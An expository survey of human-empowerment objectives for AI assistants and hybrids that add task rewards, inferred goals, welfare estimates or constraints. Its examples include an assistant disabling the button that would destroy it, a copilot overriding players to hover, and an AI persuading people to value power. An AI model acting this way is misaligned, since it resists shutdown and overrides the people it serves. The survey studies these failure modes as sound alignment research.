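# Combining human empowerment with inferred goals, welfare estimates or hard constraints in AI objectives

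## What a human-empowerment objective is, and why people add a second term

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI assistants, where an objective is the quantity that a system's training or planning tries to increase. A system with this objective acts to increase what a person is able to bring about. The more familiar approach is to increase some measure of what the person wants. In one version, the assistance game, a person and a machine share a single reward function, which is a rule that scores states of the world. Only the person knows the function, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. An empowerment objective avoids this inference by measuring how much the person can bring about and leaving the person to choose.

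Researchers have formalized this idea in several ways, all of which share a weakness. Using an option often closes others, so a system that maximizes a person's options can have a reason to stop the person from using them. Many designs therefore combine a measure of empowerment with another element to form a hybrid objective.

### Options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure with animals and robots in mind. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account have something in common, they observed: each gives its owner more options. Players of the board game Othello already used a crude version, the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is too crude in general, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have several. So Klyubin and colleagues borrowed a quantity from the theory of communication.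 They treated an agent's actions as a message, treated what the agent senses afterwards as the message received, and asked how much information could get through at best. Engineers call this the capacity of a channel:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the action, or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information, I, is the uncertainty about S′ before the action is known, minus the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) the agent might use to pick its actions. Later authors, including those working on assistants, often use the future state of the world instead of the sensor reading.

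A person stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room. If they pick a door at random, the outcome is uncertain by 2 bits. Knowing which door they picked removes all of that uncertainty, so their empowerment is 2 bits. With eight doors to eight different rooms, it would be 3 bits. A ninth door into one of those rooms would not increase it, because the person could still reach only eight rooms. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the general rule for a world without chance: empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

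Empowerment is zero when the person's choice doesn't affect the outcome. If every door leads to the same room, only one outcome is reachable and log2 1 = 0. If a lottery assigns one of four rooms whichever door the person chooses, the value is again 0, because the outcome is uncertain by 2 bits both before and after the choice. Noisy control gives a value between zero and that of reliable control. Two doors that each lead to the wrong room 11% of the time give about half a bit, compared with 1 bit for two reliable doors.

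The designer also has to choose how many steps to look ahead. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. On open floor it can reach five squares in one step (2.3 bits) and thirteen in two (3.7 bits). From a corner it can reach only three squares in one step (1.6 bits) and six in two (2.6 bits), so an agent that maximizes its own empowerment moves out of corners.

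An assistant applies the same calculation to someone else. Its behavior becomes part of the person's environment, and it prefers the behavior that leaves the person with greater capacity.

### What the person actually does

Klyubin's measure concerns potential only. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compared the calculation to taking out an agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body. Myers, Ellis, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, put the controller back. Their effective empowerment is

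ℰ(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γ^t · I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t), summed over time steps t

Here π_H and π_R are the policies, or rules for choosing actions, of the human and the robot. The human's action at time t is a_t, the current state is s_t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps into the future. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less and also sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to be, which is about ten steps for γ = 0.9. The formula contains no maximum and uses the human's behaviour as it is.

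In the hallway with four doors, a person who uses all the doors equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment per visit. One who chooses at random between two of them has 1 bit, and one who always takes the same door has 0. Myers and colleagues made the change for a practical reason, because a learning system has samples of what people do but not of what a more capable person might do. The change also directs help toward places the person actually goes. The drawback is that a person with completely fixed habits scores zero however many doors there are.

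Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, ℰ, and reward. The proof assumes that the person picks better actions more often than worse ones, that every state can be reached eventually, and that the person's possible reward functions spread evenly over all states. Under these assumptions, √ℰ ≤ (β/e) · J for a long enough horizon, where J is the person's average reward over all those possible reward functions and β measures how closely the person's choices track reward. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some level of average success, but it doesn't guarantee success at the person's actual goal, because the average covers every goal they might have had.

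### Power as the ability to reach goals

Goals do not appear in either formula. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that starts from them, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, narrowed down its form with a set of axioms. A goal, for them, is a set of states in which some possible wish counts as fulfilled. For each goal g they compute C, the discounted chance that the person would attain g if they were pursuing it. C is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the episode has ended without it. In every other case C is a discount factor times the expected value of C one step later, so a goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps, at a discount factor of 0.9, has C = 0.73. The person's goal-based power adds up the goals:

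I = log2 Σ C^ζ, summed over all goals g, with ζ > 1

(Heitzig and Potham's I is a different quantity from the mutual information above.) The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. With ζ = 2, no discounting and each final outcome counted as one goal, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, and log2 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, and the person can secure each with a probability of at most 1/2. That gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and log2 1 = 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases because the outcome reveals which option the person took. Goal-based power would also be 1 bit in both cases if ζ were 1.

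Heitzig and Potham argue from symmetry for setting ζ to 2 rather than some other number above 1. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log2 k bits. With ζ = 2, the formula gives −log2 k when chance alone picks among the k outcomes, so full control and pure chance are equally far from zero.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
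| Four reliable doors, person uses all equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four reliable doors, person always takes the same one | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All four doors lead to one room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lottery picks one of four rooms | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Choice between two coin tosses, each chosen half the time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All values are in bits, for a single choice without discounting.

C also depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, and this changes what an assistant would do. For example, an assistant that maximizes channel capacity would put as many options on a menu as it can. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people pick the wrong item more often as the menu grows, and the best length is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β again measures how reliably a person picks what they want. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six items.

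Different measures of empowerment can lead an assistant to make different choices. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved that goal-based power gives a lower bound on information-theoretic empowerment. If a person can attain many different goals, their actions must carry a good deal of information about the future. But actions can also carry a lot of information without helping the person attain many goals. For example, ten switches that work lamps in an abandoned building give a person 10 bits of influence, while four buttons that each deliver one thing the person might want give only 2. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity, the information-theoretic measure, would install the switches. Even in simulations of random one-step environments designed to exclude such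 extreme cases, the measures the researchers compared agreed on the best state only about half the time. The researchers do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

### Two reasons to adopt such an objective

Reward functions are hard to write or infer. Klyubin and colleagues objected in 2005 that designers had to build and adjust utility functions case by case. Human users add to the difficulty because, as Myers and colleagues point out, they act against their own stated goals, change their minds or do not know what they want. A system that optimizes a slightly wrong reward can do serious harm. Heitzig and Potham add that the same behaviour can fit several different goals, so observing a person for longer may not reveal which one they have. Their measure requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them, which already involves some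 choices about value, but it does not require a belief about which goal a particular person has.

Leaving out reward inference can also work better in practice, at least in small worlds. Myers and colleagues tested their empowerment assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. No real people took part, and the assistant's partner was a program trained to copy human play. In three kitchens, their assistant had average scores of 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3. An assistant that inferred a reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that moved at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. An older empowerment method, which estimated a person's options from random trial runs, did worse than random play in all three kitchens, so performance depends a good deal on how one estimates empowerment.

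*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models that help people write code. The method finds stretches of human-written text that a language model can easily predict. It trains the assistant to supply the longest continuation whose overall likelihood stays above a threshold, and then to stop. Predictable text shows little of the writer's influence, so the assistant fills in the boilerplate and the programmer makes the design decisions. The assistant does not need to infer what the program is for.

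The other reason is that people should make their own decisions. Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions rather than choosing the best outcome in advance. Some of this deference follows from the mathematics. Heitzig and Potham show that a system maximizing goal-based power would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, because the order might have been given by mistake. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, it asks for confirmation once and then obeys. It obeys because a person whose orders never took effect could not attain the goals behind them.

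Cannell (2022) makes the most ambitious case for a human-empowerment objective in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Cannell argues that knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with nearly any long-term aim, so a machine that secures them for people serves their values without having to learn what those values are. People's more particular values are also the most likely to change, and a powerful system could do lasting damage if it fixed today's version in place or got it slightly wrong.

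### Options that nobody uses

If the hallway in the earlier example has eight doors, and each one locks behind whoever walks through, a person has 3 bits of empowerment in the hallway and none in any of the rooms. An assistant rewarded with this score at every step earns 3 for each step the person spends in the hallway and nothing once they leave. Its best plan is to keep the person in the hallway, no matter which room they want to be in.

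People often make choices that reduce their future options. Myers and colleagues, who proposed effective empowerment, give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs people from having children for that reason. They list this problem as perhaps the main risk of their method. Salge and colleagues had conceded in 2013 that an agent maximizing its own empowerment will not seek out a state that offers few options, even if that is the state somebody wants.

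Replies to Cannell's essay made the same objection in terms of money. One commenter, crediting another named Charlie Steiner, wrote that such an AI would aim for people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Steiner argued that changing what people want would serve the objective just as well as stopping them from spending. The AI would therefore have a reason to persuade them to value power for its own sake, and people who started out with quite different aims would all end up alike. Another commenter gave the examples of tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, who limit their own options on purpose because committing to something is the point. The same commenter cited an experiment in which a co-pilot program for a simulated moon lander hovered and would not land when empowerment was weighted too heavily.

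Cannell argues that the conflict arises only over short horizons. Hovering keeps options open for a few seconds, but a pilot with limited fuel and years of a mission ahead keeps more of them open by landing. As the horizon lengthens, Cannell claims, the best plan for gaining power and the best plan for almost any set of values become the same. This resolves the lander example but not the savings account, because a longer horizon gives a pure maximizer more reason to postpone spending. A commenter noted that no cutoff looks right, since one that is too short makes the system myopic and one that is too long makes it hoard. Having a child is also a long-term decision, so the argument doesn't explain that case either. Cannell concedes some of this with the "almost" in his title. He would use empowerment for the long-term part of what people value and a learned model of their values for the short-term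 part, which is already a hybrid objective.

Goal-based power reduces the problem but does not remove it. A goal counts only if the person could attain it, so an assistant that blocked every exit from the hallway would lower the person's score while they were still in it. That is why Heitzig and Potham's system obeys in the end. But their objective also adds up power over future moments, and an irreversible act still lowers every later term in that sum. In one of their models, the assistant can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, it disables only the destroy button, because the person might press it and permanently lose the assistant's help.

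### Empowerment plus something else

What all these cases lack is a term that registers the good of using an option. The usual remedy is to add one:

maximize X + λ · (human empowerment)

The weight λ sets how much empowerment counts relative to the other term, X. If λ is 0, empowerment has no effect, and if λ is very large, the hoarding comes back. Researchers have proposed three kinds of X, and a fourth design that doesn't use a sum.

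- A fixed task reward. The designers write X in advance, for instance as points for a safe landing. This works where everyone knows the task beforehand. Nobody has written a reward for family life, so here X would have nothing to set against the lost holidays.
- An inferred goal. X is the success of the person at whatever the system believes they are trying to do, judged from behaviour or feedback. If the couple's conduct shows that they want a child, the system helps them. Heitzig and Potham mention a variant without a separate X: keep the sum over goals, but weight each goal by the system's current belief that the person holds it. The speed at which those beliefs change then places the system somewhere between a pure empowerer, which never learns the goal, and an ordinary assistant.
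- A welfare estimate. X is a prediction of how well the person's life will go, whatever they are trying to do. The system helps if it predicts that parenthood will be good for this couple, and it may resist if it predicts the opposite.
- A hard constraint. One quantity becomes a limit that the system may not cross, and the system maximizes the other within that limit. A designer could forbid any interference with decisions about children and let the system maximize empowerment everywhere else. Heitzig and Potham suggest the reverse arrangement, in which the system serves its current user's inferred goals but takes only those actions that it does not expect to reduce people's combined power in the long run. They warn that a cruder rule, under which that power may never fall at all, could leave the system with no permitted action.

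## Adding a task reward with a fixed weight

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained the copilot program that hovered above the moon and would not land. As far as they knew, theirs was the first study to try an empowerment objective for assistants on real people. The title stands for "assistance via empowerment", and the paper presents the method as a way to help people without inferring their goals. But the objective was a hybrid from the start:

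R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · ℰ_human(s_h)

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human, ℰ_human is an estimate of the human's empowerment, and c_emp is the weight λ. Du and colleagues intended R_original to cover general requirements unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, but in the lander experiment it did much more than that.

### The lander and its copilot

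In the video game Lunar Lander, the player uses one main thruster and two side thrusters to try to land a craft between two flags, whose position changes from game to game. Landing there earns points, while crashing, running out of time or flying off the screen loses them. The copilot is a program that replaces the player's command with its own only when it estimates that the player's command is worse than the best one by more than a set margin. It was also rewarded for landing between the flags, but its inputs did not include their position. It received only the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 commands.

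The copilot could therefore do better at its task by using those commands as clues to where the player was heading. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *AvE* (2020), pointed out that this looked like the true reward plus a bonus. It seemed to be the same combination of goal-based and goal-free assistance that the paper left for future work.

Computing true empowerment at every step would have been too slow for live play, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. From the current state, the program simulates 10 flights with random thruster commands and takes the variance of the craft's final positions. This variance is higher for a steady craft with room around it than for one about to hit the ground, because the steady craft can end up in more places. Researchers know that a pendulum's true empowerment is highest when it is balanced upright, and the proxy also peaks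 there.

Variance is a crude substitute for empowerment because it doesn't separate the effects of actions from those of chance. The lottery over four rooms gives a person no empowerment, but their final position varies as much as it would with four working doors. The same NeurIPS referee asked what a wheelchair with this bonus would do at a road. Using the pedestrian crossing leads almost surely to the other side, while crossing elsewhere has many possible outcomes and so scores higher. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes equal noise in every state.

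The bonus also poses a problem specific to assistance, because it depends on the state of the craft and not on who is flying it. The player and the copilot fly the same craft, and the simulated flights use random commands from neither of them. A copilot could therefore ignore the player completely without losing any of the bonus, as long as it kept the craft steady.

### Results with simulated pilots

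Du and colleagues first tested the copilot on simulated pilots. They trained a program that could see the flags, then impaired it in four ways. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. The table gives each pilot's percentage of successful landings with its best copilot, over 100 games and averaged over 10 random seeds.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
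|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Moves only left and right | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The unimpaired program landed 58.2% of the time without a copilot. The bonus helped most with the pilot that gave wrong commands, which did worse with an ordinary copilot than with none. The bonus made no real difference to the pilot that repeated commands.

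The bonus raised the landing rate from 5.9% to 9.7% even with a pilot that does nothing. That pilot's commands contain no information about the flags, and there is no one whose control the copilot could increase, so some of the benefit must come from steadier flying regardless of the pilot.

### Results with people

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played the game. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with a copilot whose reward included the bonus and 50 with one whose reward did not. They did not know how the copilots differed, and Du and colleagues balanced the order. Each copilot had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats itself, and kept training as the person played. A NeurIPS referee doubted that the copilot could learn much from a person in only 50 games. Participants landed 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it, a difference very unlikely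 to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

Both copilots earned points for landing. The study is therefore good evidence that an empowerment bonus improves a copilot that already has the right task reward. No participant played with a copilot that had only the bonus, so the study did not test whether the bonus would be enough by itself. Du and colleagues did test empowerment without a task reward, comparing it with goal inference in a small grid world.

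The survey results were weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. They also agreed somewhat less that the copilot with the bonus often overrode useful commands (4.5 against 5.35). With seven such questions, there is a fair chance that at least one will show a difference by luck, so Du and colleagues multiplied each p-value by seven. That raised the p-value for felt control from 0.025 to 0.175, which is not significant. The only difference that remained significant was that participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). When participants compared the two copilots directly, the average answer was 4.9, slightly in favour of the bonus, and the most common answer was 7, a strong preference for it.

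Twenty people are too few to rule out a real gain in players' sense of control. But their comments suggest that the copilot gave them more time to steer, by keeping the craft stable and slow, while reducing their control over the side thrusters. The clearest benefit was success at the task, although an empowerment objective is mainly meant to give people control.

### Why the copilot hovered

As Du and colleagues raised the weight c_emp, the copilot focused more on keeping the craft stable. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

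As in the hallway with the locking doors, the bonus arrives at every step until the person commits to something, here a landing, while the landing reward arrives only once. If a landing is worth 100 points and a game can last 1,000 steps, hovering until the end earns more than landing if the weighted bonus exceeds 0.1 points per step, ignoring discounting and the penalty for running out of time. A NeurIPS referee suspected that the bonus also discourages approaching the goal. Near the goal, more of the simulated flights end in the same place, so their variance falls.

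One way to remove the incentive to wait is to reward changes in a quantity instead of its level. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), a theoretical paper about an agent's own control over its surroundings, adds a term of this kind to a task reward. The agent has a gap to close, measured by a quantity Φ, and at each step it earns a fixed multiple of the amount by which Φ has fallen. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel:

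Σ (Φ_t − Φ_{t+1}) = Φ_start − Φ_end

An agent cannot collect more of this bonus by staying where it is. If the lander's copilot earned its bonus in the same way, hovering would add nothing. Landing would still bring a one-time penalty, because a craft on the ground has few options left, so the designers would need a weight small enough for the landing reward to exceed that penalty.

### A Bellman equation for reward plus empowerment

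A test in one game cannot settle whether a sum of reward and empowerment has a well-defined best solution. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) proved in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* that one version does. Their result concerns the agent's own empowerment rather than a human's. They have in mind a robot that learns a task faster because it also seeks influence over its surroundings.

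Their starting point is Bellman's principle, on which most planning methods rest. According to the principle, the value of a state is the highest available total of the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Leibfried and colleagues extend it to an agent that maximizes the expected value of

Σ γ^t · [R(s_t, a_t) + λ · log( p(a_t | s_{t+1}, s_t) / π(a_t | s_t) )]

In this formula, π is the probability with which the agent chooses the action, and p is the probability that it chose that action, given where it ended up. If the agent picks one of four doors at random, π is 1/4. When each door leads to a different room, the room is enough to tell which door it took, so p is 1 and the logarithm is 2 bits. When all four doors lead to the same room, p is also 1/4 and the logarithm is 0. On average, this logarithm equals the mutual information between the action and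 the outcome. Leibfried and colleagues weight each term separately, but only the ratio between the weights affects which behaviour is best, so a single λ is enough.

Because p depends on π, the agent changes the reward for an action by changing how it behaves, whereas in ordinary planning that reward is fixed in advance. Leibfried and colleagues therefore compute p with the behaviour held fixed, then compute the best behaviour with p held fixed, and repeat until neither changes. An outer loop then updates the value of every state. They prove that if the task reward is bounded, each state has exactly one optimal value and the procedure converges to it. The error bound is multiplied by γ in each round of the outer loop, so for γ = 0.95 it halves about every 14 rounds.

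The best policy still chooses less rewarding actions some of the time. Suppose one of the four rooms contains a reward of 1 and the others contain nothing. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the policy chooses the rewarded door about 48% of the time and each of the others about 17% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it chooses the rewarded door more than 99.9% of the time.

Leibfried and colleagues also computed values for small grid worlds, including one in which reaching the goal ended the episode. In that world, the goal had a low value when the agent maximized empowerment alone, much as landing had a low value for the copilot when the weight on empowerment was too large.

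Leibfried and colleagues ran their larger experiments on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They tested the objective above and a second design, in which the agent first learns how empowering each state is and then receives that value as a bonus. Adding empowerment often sped up early learning, for example in a four-legged robot called Ant. By the end of training, the first design beat two of three standard methods on almost every task but did not consistently beat the strongest one. Adding the bonus to the strongest method did not always improve it. They say the lack of consistent improvement is unsurprising, because a task may give high rewards in states where the agent has few options.

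The proof does not automatically extend to assistants, because the theorem covers a single agent that chooses its actions and has its own influence measured. If the bonus is a fixed number for each state, as in the lander game, the assistant faces an ordinary planning problem, which requires no new theorem. But a person's options usually depend on what the assistant will do next. The person's empowerment then changes with the assistant's policy, and the assistant does not control the person whose influence is being measured.

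### The most empowering way to reach a set reward

A designer can also avoid putting a price on empowerment. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, ask how much empowerment an agent can have while still doing well enough at a task:

maximize I(A; S′) over p(a), subject to: expected Q(s, A) ≥ Q̄

Here A is a sequence of the agent's next h actions, and Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out A and then acts as well as possible. Q̄ is the lowest value of Q the designer will accept. The empowerment is the agent's own, as in the work of Leibfried and colleagues.

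For example, suppose the short route to a goal takes 10 steps through a narrow tunnel and the open route takes 12. If the designer allows 12 steps, the agent can take either route and chooses the open one. If the designer allows only 11, the agent has to take the tunnel. Most designers would find it easier to set a step limit than to decide how many extra steps each bit of empowerment is worth.

But Catenacci Volpi and Polani note that an agent that moves toward states with many acceptable options may never reach the goal. The condition covers only the next h actions and assumes perfect behaviour after that, so the agent could waste a little time at every step, always assuming it will hurry later. They constructed a separate policy that scores reward and empowerment together. They first tried to recompute the policy and the empowerment from each other in turn, but the results oscillated and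 never settled.

They also had no good rule for choosing Q̄ in each state. In this kind of constrained problem, each limit has a multiplier, μ, which sets the weight of reward relative to empowerment. They used the same μ in every state, which brings back the fixed weight. A larger μ puts more weight on reward, the opposite of λ.

In the experiments, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on μ. In a grid world with a tunnel on the shortest route, an agent with μ = 0.03 stopped at the entrance. With μ = 0.04 it stopped one step inside, and with μ = 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that keeping options open makes sense for an agent whose goal may change, although stopping early looks like a failure if the goal is certain. They tested this in a larger grid, where the empowered agent took a longer way around a tunnel and the goal moved to a random place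 after five to eight steps. Although the test was designed to favour flexibility, over 10,000 simulations the empowered agent did no worse than one that had set out on the shortest route, and possibly only slightly better.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that a companion character in a video game could use their method to carry out another task while increasing the player's empowerment. Similarly, a copilot could choose the policy that gives the player the most control while still landing, say, 90% as often as the best copilot. Applied to the whole flight, that rule would exclude endless hovering, but the designers would have to know that the player wants to land.

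### Choosing the weight when nobody knows the goal

Du and colleagues tried a range of weights and kept the one that produced the most landings. Leibfried and colleagues likewise chose their weights after initial experiments on two of the robot tasks, where the simulator supplied a score. If nobody knows what the person is trying to do, there is no score for comparing weights. The weight that worked best for landing would be a bad choice for a player who wanted to stay in the air and look at the craters. That player might be happy with a weight that made the copilot hover.

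A weight chosen in one setting is also a poor guide to the right weight in another. The lander's bonus is a variance of positions, so expressing those positions in centimetres instead of metres would make the same c_emp count 10,000 times as much. Measuring empowerment in bits avoids this problem, but the weights still don't transfer between settings. In the tunnel experiment of Catenacci Volpi and Polani, the agent's behaviour changed between μ = 0.03 and μ = 0.17. In another of their grids, where the agent had to choose between a small penalty and a patch of unreliable ground, it accepted the penalty at μ = 6.7 and crossed the unreliable ground at μ = 10.2. Both experiments used a four-step horizon.

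Recent systems that share control between people and machines still use weights of this kind. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a program that decides how far to blend a person's commands with a robot's. The program's reward has five terms, whose weights the researchers set by random search. A single setting may not suit everyone. *SAPS* (2026), a paper about steering robots that also run a pretrained model, cites a study of 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred to keep control even when it made their performance worse.

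A system could instead adjust the weights for each person. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) does this for people learning to land a simulated quadrotor. Everyone starts with equal weights on the tutor's objectives. After each phase of practice, an algorithm updates the weights from the learner's data and produces a new tutoring policy. Learners also report how confident they are of landing safely and how heavy the mental workload feels. But none of the weighted objectives is empowerment, and the goal of landing is given from the outset.

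The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* has no task reward, but the researchers still had to choose its likelihood threshold. They set it to about 80% in tests with a simulated programmer, then lowered it to about 6% for real people because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer that version. Du and colleagues instead chose their weight based on simulated pilots' landings and used the same value for real pilots. In the coding assistant's main study, 18 programmers compared the 6% version with an untrained model that made short suggestions, and 78% said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more.

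## Adding an inferred goal

Du and colleagues could write a landing reward in advance because they knew what their players were trying to do. For most of the things people might want help with, nobody has such a score. An assistant can instead estimate the person's goal from their actions and help with that. A hybrid objective built this way is

Σ b(g) · C(g) + λ · (human empowerment), where the sum runs over the goals g in the goal set

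The goal set contains the goals that the system treats as possible. The system currently assigns probability b(g) to goal g, and C(g) is the person's chance of attaining g, as in goal-based power. The sum is the goal-inference term.

With λ = 0, this is roughly the objective of an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined a version in which the person and the robot both know the initial probability of each reward function. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches the robot what the reward function is, although the designers don't directly reward teaching or learning.

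### From actions to probabilities

To infer a goal, the system needs a starting probability for each one and a model of how people behave when they have it. In the usual model, a person with goal g picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q(a, g)), where Q measures how well the action serves the goal and β again measures how reliably the person picks what they want. After each action, the system multiplies every goal's probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have acted this way. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

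new b(g) = b(g) · P(a | g) / Σ b(g′) · P(a | g′)

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) works through a case with two possible goals. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, starting from a stack of two. If the person wants an L, the stack needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. If they want the other shape, the next block has to go at the side.

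Suppose the person wants the other shape and the robot starts out 70% sure of the L. The person places a block at the side, which someone who wanted the other shape would certainly do and someone who wanted the L would do half the time. The robot's probability for the other shape rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46. It still considers the L more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the L. Putting the person's block on top would not have prevented this, because that only makes sense for an L. Lazarski and Fisac show that the person cannot correct the robot whenever it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, even if the robot assumes that people act perfectly rationally.

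Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that treats actions as deliberate signals. A person who wanted the L and knew that the robot was watching would put the block on top, because that placement is unambiguous. If the person puts the block at the side instead, the robot infers that they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a robot reasoning this way identifies the goal in a single step, whatever it believed at first, in games where each goal has its own unambiguous signal. They call this robot maximally empowering because the person can communicate and achieve any of the goals, although its objective contains no empowerment term.

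The drawback is that some people don't think about what their actions signal. A person who wanted the L and happened to place the side block first would get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot is still more responsive to people's actions than one that reads those actions literally. But people cannot signal a goal that is missing from the robot's list.

### A block on the goal

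Du and colleagues tested an incomplete list in the small grid world where they compared goal inference with empowerment. A simulated person always tries to step toward a goal square, but blocks too heavy for them to move stand in the way. An assistant can slide a block into any free neighbouring square. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one layout the person starts in the centre with a block on each side, and in the other, in a corner behind two blocks.

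One assistant inferred the person's goal by updating the probabilities of possible goals after each of the person's actions. Another maximized the person's empowerment. Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final positions of the person and the blocks. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

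| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers from two goals, true one listed | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers from two goals, true one missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers, with every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

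With a short and correct list of candidate goals, inference was as reliable as empowerment and got the trapped person out of the centre in about half as many steps. When the true goal was missing from the list, inference failed in almost half of the centre trials. The averages cover only successful trials, so the 2.27 steps in the third row exclude that assistant's 50 failures and do not show that it was faster.

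The failures happened when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and pushed a block onto the goal square. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Because the person had stopped moving, the assistant got no new evidence about the goal, and nothing changed until time ran out. Du and colleagues point out that switching to the empowerment objective at that moment would solve the problem, because moving the block away gives the person more room. They suggest hybrid methods as future work.

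A switch of this kind needs a trigger, and the obvious one is that the person has stopped moving. Standing still is also evidence about goals, because someone who could walk freely to a square but doesn't probably doesn't want to go there, which makes the blocked squares more likely goals. An assistant that drew this conclusion could have recovered without an empowerment term if its list of possible goals included every square, but not if the true goal was missing from the list.

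Long lists of possible goals are also less of an obstacle than they were in 2020. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work on assistance games considered around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10^400. Length is therefore no longer a good reason to give up on inference, although goals missing from the list may be.

### Harder grids and a weak opponent

Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, repeated the grid experiment with up to ten blocks. Their assistant learns to predict the future with and without the person's latest action as an input. The difference between the predictions measures how much the action mattered, and the assistant is rewarded for increasing it. With two blocks, the assistant eventually performed about as well as Du's empowerment method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it was clearly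 better. Du's method did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and goal inference and a method that learns a reward function from behaviour failed on every version except the easiest.

The same reward-learning method had failed to clearly beat random play in the Overcooked kitchens, so it is a weak baseline. Its results show that the method is hard to get working, but they are far from showing that an assistant cannot learn goals.

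One episode from Overcooked is more informative than the scores. The simulated person put an onion into an empty pot even though another pot was nearly full. The empowerment assistant waited for this, then added an onion to the same pot. An assistant with the goal of making soup as soon as possible would probably have topped up the nearly full one. The empowerment assistant followed the person's lead by increasing the effect of their actions, without any estimate of what they wanted.

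### Empowerment as a belief about goals

Myers and colleagues prove that a person with high effective empowerment is guaranteed some average reward, and their proof relies on goal inference. They show that, over a long horizon, a person's actions cannot carry more information about the future than about the person's reward function. The actions carry a lot of information about the reward function only if they earn considerably more reward than random actions would. Effective empowerment can therefore be high only where an observer could learn a good deal about the person's goal by watching them.

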